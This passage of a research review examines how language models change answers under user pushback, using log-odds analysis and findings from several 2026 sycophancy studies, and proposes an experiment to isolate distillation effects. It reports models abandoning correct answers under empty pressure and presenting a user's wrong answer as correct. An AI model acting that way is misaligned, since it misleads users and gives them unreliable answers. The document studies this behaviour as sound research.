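With a standard deviation of 20 points for the true beliefs and 5 for the error, this is −0.06. Independent error of this kind can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and it suggests that real entrenchment was stronger than they measured. But it also makes the ranking of models less reliable, because R1 could have scored lower if its reasoning was harder to rate accurately.

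The judging procedure may have introduced an error in the other direction. The published prompt shows the judge all the steps at once and has it rate every belief together, so the ending can influence its rating of the beginning. Suppose the true starting beliefs again vary by 20 points, the true changes vary by 10 and are unrelated to them, and a fifth of each change leaks into the starting rating. The slope would be about 0.04 without any entrenchment, as large as many of the forecasting scores. The prompt also has the judge give its own probability as an independent observer, which may differ from the probability the model's text expresses.

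Akke and colleagues corrected for random error by using the belief from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the current change. On a simulated rational agent with noisy measurements, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. They then applied the correction to five reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the models chose chemistry and protein experiments and saw the results. All five overreacted to new data, and none became entrenched.

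The two studies are compatible if models hold firmly to their conclusions when they have only their own text but overreact to new input. Gemma responded in much this way to its own answer and the adviser's. If the pattern is general, a model's entrenchment score from reasoning alone won't predict how it responds to a user.

A more basic objection is that a reasoning trace contains computation but no new evidence, while Bayes' rule describes how to respond to evidence. An ideal reasoner would already see every consequence of what it knew, so a trace would not help it. A trace does help a real model, whose beliefs may then move predictably for a good reason. If the answers it initially holds at 70% confidence are right 90% of the time, careful reasoning should raise that confidence, and the slope will be positive because the initial estimates were too low. If those answers are right 70% of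 the time, reasoning should confirm only 70% of them, and average confidence should stay at 70%. A positive slope therefore shows either underconfident initial estimates or biased reasoning, and distinguishing them requires an answer key, which questions of opinion lack. On the forecasts, where higher scores went with worse accuracy, bias is the more likely explanation.

A Martingale Score of zero does not show that a model updates well. A model that never changes its beliefs, whatever it reads, also scores exactly zero, because its change on every question is zero.

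## Tests that tell honest uncertainty from degraded commitment

Suppose two models answer questions with two options, and after the same objection each repeats its answer 70% of the time, a flip rate of 30%. Before the objection, the unsure model gave that answer 73% of the time and the pliable model gave it 95% of the time.

The difference between honest uncertainty and degraded commitment shows up in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a given piece of evidence shifts an ideal reasoner's log-odds by the same amount whatever its starting probability.

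| | Before | Log-odds before | Shift | Log-odds after | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure model | 73% | 0.99 | −0.15 | 0.84 | 70% |
| Pliable model | 95% | 2.94 | −2.10 | 0.84 | 70% |

The flip rate determines only the log-odds after the objection. Many combinations of starting log-odds and shift give the same final value of 0.84, so a researcher also has to measure the model's answer without the objection.

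Under Bayes' rule, a shift of 0.15 is justified if users object to wrong answers about 1.16 times as often as to right ones, and a shift of 2.1 is justified if they do so about 8 times as often. The unsure model shifts about as much as an unexplained complaint warrants, while the pliable model shifts as much as a fairly good argument would warrant.

That verdict assumes that the models' probabilities are calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues had to use a temperature of 3.3, which divides log-odds by 3.3, to make Gemma's confidence match its accuracy. If the pliable model needed the same correction, its 95% confidence would become 71%, and its shift would be 0.64. A shift of that size would be right if users objected to wrong answers 1.9 times as often as to right ones, which is quite plausible.

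### Margin and sensitivity in 56 models

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured truth margin and sensitivity to manipulation separately in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. The truth margin is the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one under a neutral prompt, and sensitivity to manipulation is how much pressure changes that margin. They correspond to what Yao and colleagues call the "lead" and the "push". A model flips when the push exceeds the lead.

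This rule counts a flip only when the wrong answer becomes the more probable one. Both models in the example still give their answer a probability of 70%, so the rule would count no flips and would miss even the pliable model's shift of 2.1.

Eight kinds of pressure involved endorsing a wrong answer. Flip rates ranged from 17%, when a very unsure user endorsed it, to 55%, when an expert argued for it. Five controls mentioned the user's occupation or age, or an unspecified reward, without endorsing an answer, and caused flips less than 1% of the time.

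De Marez and colleagues also compared 23 base models with their instruct versions on the same items. Instruction tuning raised the median margin by 10.75 and cut the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. The instruct models shifted 2.67 further under pressure, but their margins were also spread 3.9 times as widely. Sharpening a distribution multiplies all its log-odds, so a margin of 2 and a shift of 1 can become a margin of 4 and a shift of 2 without changing which answer wins. When the team divided each shift by the spread of the model's own margins, the difference in sensitivity to pressure was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the gain in margin remained large.

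Comparisons of distilled and undistilled models need the same correction, because RLVR and imitation sharpen answers to different degrees. The study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, and its models answered without writing a reasoning trace.

### Asking again without pressure

The simplest way to estimate the margin is to ask the same question repeatedly in fresh conversations. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, included a version of this test for nine frontier models acting as judges, for example deciding whether a text was toxic. The researchers repeated the request, added random characters to the system prompt, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Although none of this added new information, it changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

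Pushback changed many more verdicts, with headline figures of 25% to 71% under fixed pushback and 62% to 91% under an AI persuader that adapts to the judge's replies. According to the detailed results, these are ranges across judging tasks, averaged over the nine judges. The 25% to 71% range matches the results for one challenge, a made-up claim that three reviewers disagreed, on two-way verdicts. A simple counterargument changed as few as 2.2% of verdicts on a five-point scale. The persuader's range probably counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded, because conversations with a persuader changed only about half of the verdicts on average by the tenth turn.

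The researchers had also selected borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the rates under fixed pushback were 5 to 13 points lower.

Stability under repetition was a poor guide to firmness. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 2% of its verdicts without pressure, the lowest rate, but 44% under sustained pressure. The test used a temperature of zero where possible, and at that setting a model with a 60/40 preference gives nearly the same verdict every time. Repeated trials need ordinary sampling to show how strong the preference is. They also need a control with a neutral second message, because a fresh conversation doesn't contain the model's earlier answer.

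Disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure predicted verdict changes better than repetition did, with average absolute rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.42. Verdicts changed more often on contested cases, as we would expect if the changes reflected honest uncertainty. The three judges that ran with reasoning on also kept the most verdicts. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 kept 81% of its verdicts, while the non-reasoning version kept 65%.

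### Can the model solve the question at all?

Asking a model the same question repeatedly also shows whether it has good grounds for its answer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used this method on eight models with reasoning off, and tested two of them again at maximum reasoning. Each model was asked 200 questions under 13 pressure conditions. In one condition the user only repeated an answer or opinion, and in the others the user added a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal. Every conversation began with the question alone, so the first answers in the other 12 conversations about a question served as repeats without pressure. Two judge models labelled 103,939 replies.

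On logic puzzles where refuting the user's answer took at least four clues, the models adopted that answer in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and in 35.5% when they could rarely or never solve it. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes conformity driven by uncertainty from conformity driven by sycophancy.

A model with weak grounds for its answer should be easy to persuade, so we would expect part of the 35.5% if the model were honestly uncertain. But an honestly uncertain model would also say that it couldn't solve the puzzle. A model that instead presents the user's answer as correct has replaced one unsupported conclusion with another.

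At maximum reasoning, neither model adopted a wrong answer in any conversation about puzzles or equations (0 of 548 and 0 of 648), though the team excluded replies to some of the hardest items because Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of tokens. Both models also solved nearly all the hard puzzles at the first attempt, with GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rising from 24.4% to 98.1%. Reasoning may therefore have protected their answers by raising the margin without changing their sensitivity. On personal choices, which have no solution to find, GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the user's choice 91.0% of the time without reasoning and 89.6% with it, while Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%.

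In Yang and colleagues' study, the type of question mattered far more than the kind of pressure. Models adopted the user's position on 1.3% of easily checked facts and 77.0% of personal choices. Over all questions, the rate was 15.0% with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals. De Marez and colleagues found large differences between kinds of pressure, but they varied how certain the user sounded and who endorsed the answer, whereas Yang and colleagues used the same confident assertion in every condition.

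### Flips away from right and wrong answers

A model that reconsiders well should drop wrong answers more readily than right ones. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026), five models judged 304 causal arguments, and the user then told them they were probably wrong and should rethink. The bad flip rate is the share of right first answers that a model changed, and the good flip rate is the share of wrong first answers that it changed.

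| Model | Bad flip rate (%) | Good flip rate (%) | Right at first (%) | Right at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.7 | 64.9 | 87.8 | 84.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 61.8 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 37.9 | 33.3 | 98.0 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.2 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 27.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.8 | 5.4 | 81.6 | 20.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect good flip rate, but this was based on only about ten wrong answers, and it also abandoned three quarters of its right ones. GPT-5.2 and GPT-3.5 come closest to the pattern expected from honest uncertainty.

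A model that drops wrong answers much more often than right ones hasn't necessarily found its mistakes. Wrong answers usually have smaller margins, so the same pressure changes more of them. If a model gives its right answers a probability of 90% and its wrong ones 60%, a shift of 1 in log-odds against each answer makes it drop 23% of the right answers and 64% of the wrong ones. This is consistent with honest uncertainty, because a model should give up its less certain answers first. To find out whether the model also detects errors, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers with the same starting margin.

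A drift towards one label can produce the same gap. If most of the arguments in a test are flawed and the challenge makes a model say "flawed" more often, the model will correct many errors without examining any argument. A test with equal numbers of sound and flawed arguments would prevent this.

Counting flips instead of calculating rates creates the opposite problem. In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of flips under fixed pushback moved away from the right verdict, as did 70% under the AI persuader. The researchers conclude that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment. But GPT-5.2 was five times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and the table above implies that 58% of its flips were still in the wrong direction because it started with many more right answers.

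### Empty objections and real evidence

Another test compares a model's responses to an objection that gives no reasons and to one that contains evidence. Even an objection without reasons can be evidence if the user might know something the model doesn't. Botas and colleagues, for example, chose questions where that was unlikely.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on factual and mathematical questions. If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right answer, presented either neutrally or as the user's opinion. The table gives average percentages.

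| Model | Right answers dropped under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a neutral note | Wrong answers corrected after the same note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Qwen3-8B, a distilled model, resisted empty pressure much better than the others and was only somewhat less responsive to evidence. A distilled model can evidently resist empty pressure and still respond to evidence fairly well, though the study has no undistilled version of Qwen3-8B for comparison.

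The two kinds of message were used on different questions, because one test requires the model's first answer to be right and the other requires it to be wrong. The notes also often contain the answer, so a model could copy it without weighing the evidence. A useful control would be an unsound argument of the same length, since meaningless padding has persuaded models nearly as well as real reasoning.

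Presenting a model with evidence also shows when its firmness is only stubbornness. When Ma, Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, it dropped right answers 32.9 points less often, but its rate of correcting wrong answers also fell by about 50 points. Shapira and colleagues found the same side effect. Deference to reliable sources fell nearly in proportion to deference to users, with a correlation of 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open ones. They also varied the stated accuracy of a source, and models followed the source more often as that accuracy rose. This graded test is better than a single note because it measures how much the strength of the evidence affects a model's answers.

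In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the prompt and had the user dispute it. They asked models to judge, on a four-level scale, how confident the US National Climate Assessment's authors were in each of 770 claims from the report. When the prompt contained only the claim, a user who cited other researchers reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.9% to 4.3%. Adding a summary of the evidence raised it to 38.1%.

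The same summary made Gemma-3-12B easier to sway. Its accuracy under this pressure fell from 26.9% to 16.6%, and to 11.7% when the prompt also described gaps in the research. Describing real uncertainty may give a model reasons to agree with the user. Both models did much better when the prompt included the authors' explanation of their confidence, but that text nearly states the answer.

### Do answers scatter or move to the user's suggestion?

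Koneru and colleagues also compared distilled and undistilled models. They numbered the four confidence levels from 0 to 3 and measured dispersion by the variance

Var = Σ p(v) × (v − μ)²

where μ is the average level. The variance was 0.205 to 0.285 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.067 to 0.093 for Qwen2.5-32B, with a similar gap at 14B. For comparison, a 90/10 split between neighbouring levels has a variance of 0.09, and a 70/30 split has 0.21.

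The distilled models' answers were clearly more spread out, but pressure may not be the reason. Across conditions, the distilled 32B model's variance changed by at most 0.08, less than the smallest gap between the two 32B models, so most of the difference seems to be present whatever the condition. The study also read the probabilities of the answer letters directly after the prompt, with no reasoning trace, a format in which R1's distilled models are known to answer poorly. That could explain the spread, as could the instruct models' preference training.

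The model with more concentrated answers wasn't necessarily better grounded. When the prompt gave only the claim and the user cited other researchers, Qwen2.5-32B's answers remained concentrated, but only 36% were right. A test therefore has to record which answers receive the probability as well as how widely it is spread.

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to answer B, 4% to C, and 3% each to A and D, and a user suggests C. If B falls to 40% and the other options gain in proportion, C rises to 24% and the entropy to 1.91 bits. If all the probability B loses goes to C instead, C rises to 54% and the entropy is only 1.31 bits. If the model shifts almost entirely to C, with 95% on C and 5% on B, the entropy is 0.29 bits, lower than the 0.63 bits it started with.

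This test needs at least three options, because a test with only two can't distinguish scattering from deference. The suggested option must also have started with a low probability. If C was already a strong second choice, it would gain most of the lost probability even without the suggestion.

When an answer key is available, researchers can track the probability of the correct answer alongside entropy. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* for five models that answer questions about images, after adding a misleading caption or starting the model's trace with a false statement. In Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, the false start reduced the probability of the correct answer almost to zero but changed entropy only moderately. The researchers call these models "confidently misled". SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial tended to keep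 more probability on the correct answer and become less certain. Adding "but I think" after the false statement restored much of the lost probability in Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, so they had not lost the relevant knowledge.

The starting probability of the correct answer was usually a better predictor of which answers would survive than starting entropy was. For SpaceR with a false start, the AUROCs were 0.945 for probability and 0.778 for entropy. Some of this advantage is automatic because only the probability measure uses the answer key. In the team's own RL training runs, entropy fell steadily with every kind of prompt, including one absent from the training data. Low entropy in such a model is therefore weak evidence that an answer is well grounded. For reasoning models, both measures also need averaging over many traces, since the uncertainty can be missed in a single trace.

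### Adding irrelevant text

An irrelevant document gives a model no reason to change its answer, and no user is asking it to. If its answers become more varied anyway, neither sound updating nor deference to a user explains it. Lee, Jo and colleagues (*Lost in the Noise*, 2026) tested seven reasoning models by adding random documents, unrelated chat histories or "hard negatives" (text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it) to their prompts. The entropy of the output rose steadily as the number of hard negatives increased from zero to ten.

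That increase may come from longer traces rather than less certain answers. The score averages the ten highest token entropies in a response, so a longer response has more chances to contain high values. Distractors that resembled the question also led to longer traces. The study didn't measure the entropy of the final answers.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average score fell by 64.2% with random documents and 80.6% with hard negatives, the largest falls of any model in the study. But the average is a harmonic mean, which gives very low scores great weight, and the model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 1.7 with random documents. With ordinary averages, its scores fell by about 25% and 45%, compared with 22% and 36% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The study doesn't include the Llama model that the distilled model came from, so it can't show whether distillation caused the larger falls.

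Irrelevant text can also make a question harder by obscuring the relevant details. A fairer test of commitment would add a short passage only to questions that the model still answers correctly in a fresh run with that passage in the prompt.

### An experiment that would isolate distillation

None of these studies compares several kinds of reasoning training from one starting model. An experiment that did so could train copies of a single base model, such as OLMo 3 7B, in the following ways:

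- Fine-tuning on short solutions without reasoning traces, as a control.
- Imitation of a teacher's traces, once with all the traces and once with only the correct ones.
- On-policy distillation, once with the forward divergence and once with the reverse.
- RLVR without a teacher.

Each copy would then receive the same assistant training, including conversations in which users disagree with the assistant. The researchers would keep a version of each copy from before this stage to see how much the training changes it. They should use two teachers, one that gives in easily and one that doesn't, because students can inherit this trait. They should also repeat every run with several random seeds, since Zhao and colleagues found that seeds sometimes mattered more than the choice of training data.

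The researchers would choose saved versions of the two models with equal accuracy on new questions, then compare their answers to questions both usually get right. They should first report the difference in margins, then compare shifts only among answers with similar margins. The second comparison alone would miss any effect of distillation on the margin itself.

Every model would answer each question 100 times in each of these conditions:

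- The question alone.
- A neutral second message.
- An objection without reasons.
- A suggested answer that the model considers unlikely.
- A sound argument for a different answer, on questions it first got wrong.
- An unsound argument of the same length, on all questions.
- A short irrelevant passage.

The models would reason before answering in one set of runs and answer without reasoning in another. The researchers would record the final answer, the stated confidence and the answer that the reasoning trace supports.

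One hundred runs per question are enough only if there are many questions. For the unsure model at the start of this section, the standard error of the shift on one question would be about 0.31, twice the shift. Averaging over 400 similar questions would reduce it to about 0.02. Very firm answers would need more runs, because a model that gives the same answer 100 times has no finite log-odds estimate.

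The hypotheses predict different results for a distilled model relative to the control:

| Hypothesis | No pressure | Objection without reasons | Arguments | Suggestion or irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest uncertainty | Smaller margin, calibrated confidence | Similar small shift | Sound ones have much more effect | Little effect from either |
| Degraded commitment | Similar margin | Larger shift | Sound and unsound ones have similar effects | Answers scatter after both |
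| Deference to users | Similar margin | Larger shift | Both kinds have a large effect | Answers move to the suggestion, and irrelevant text has little effect |
| Stubbornness | Similar or larger margin | Very small shift | Neither kind has much effect | Little effect from either |
| Unfamiliar format | Smaller margin only without reasoning | Larger shift only without reasoning | Weaker response to sound ones only without reasoning | Scatter only without reasoning |

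To attribute a pattern to distillation in general, the researchers would need to find it in the students of both teachers and under both imitation and on-policy distillation, but not in the control or the RLVR model. If it appeared only in students of the teacher that gives in easily, the cause would be that teacher's behaviour. If it appeared only with correct traces, the cause would be the filter. If it disappeared after assistant training, the likely cause would be the lack of such training. A distilled model could also have both a smaller margin and a larger shift. Its flipping would then come partly from honest uncertainty and partly from degraded commitment, and the experiment would measure how much came from each.
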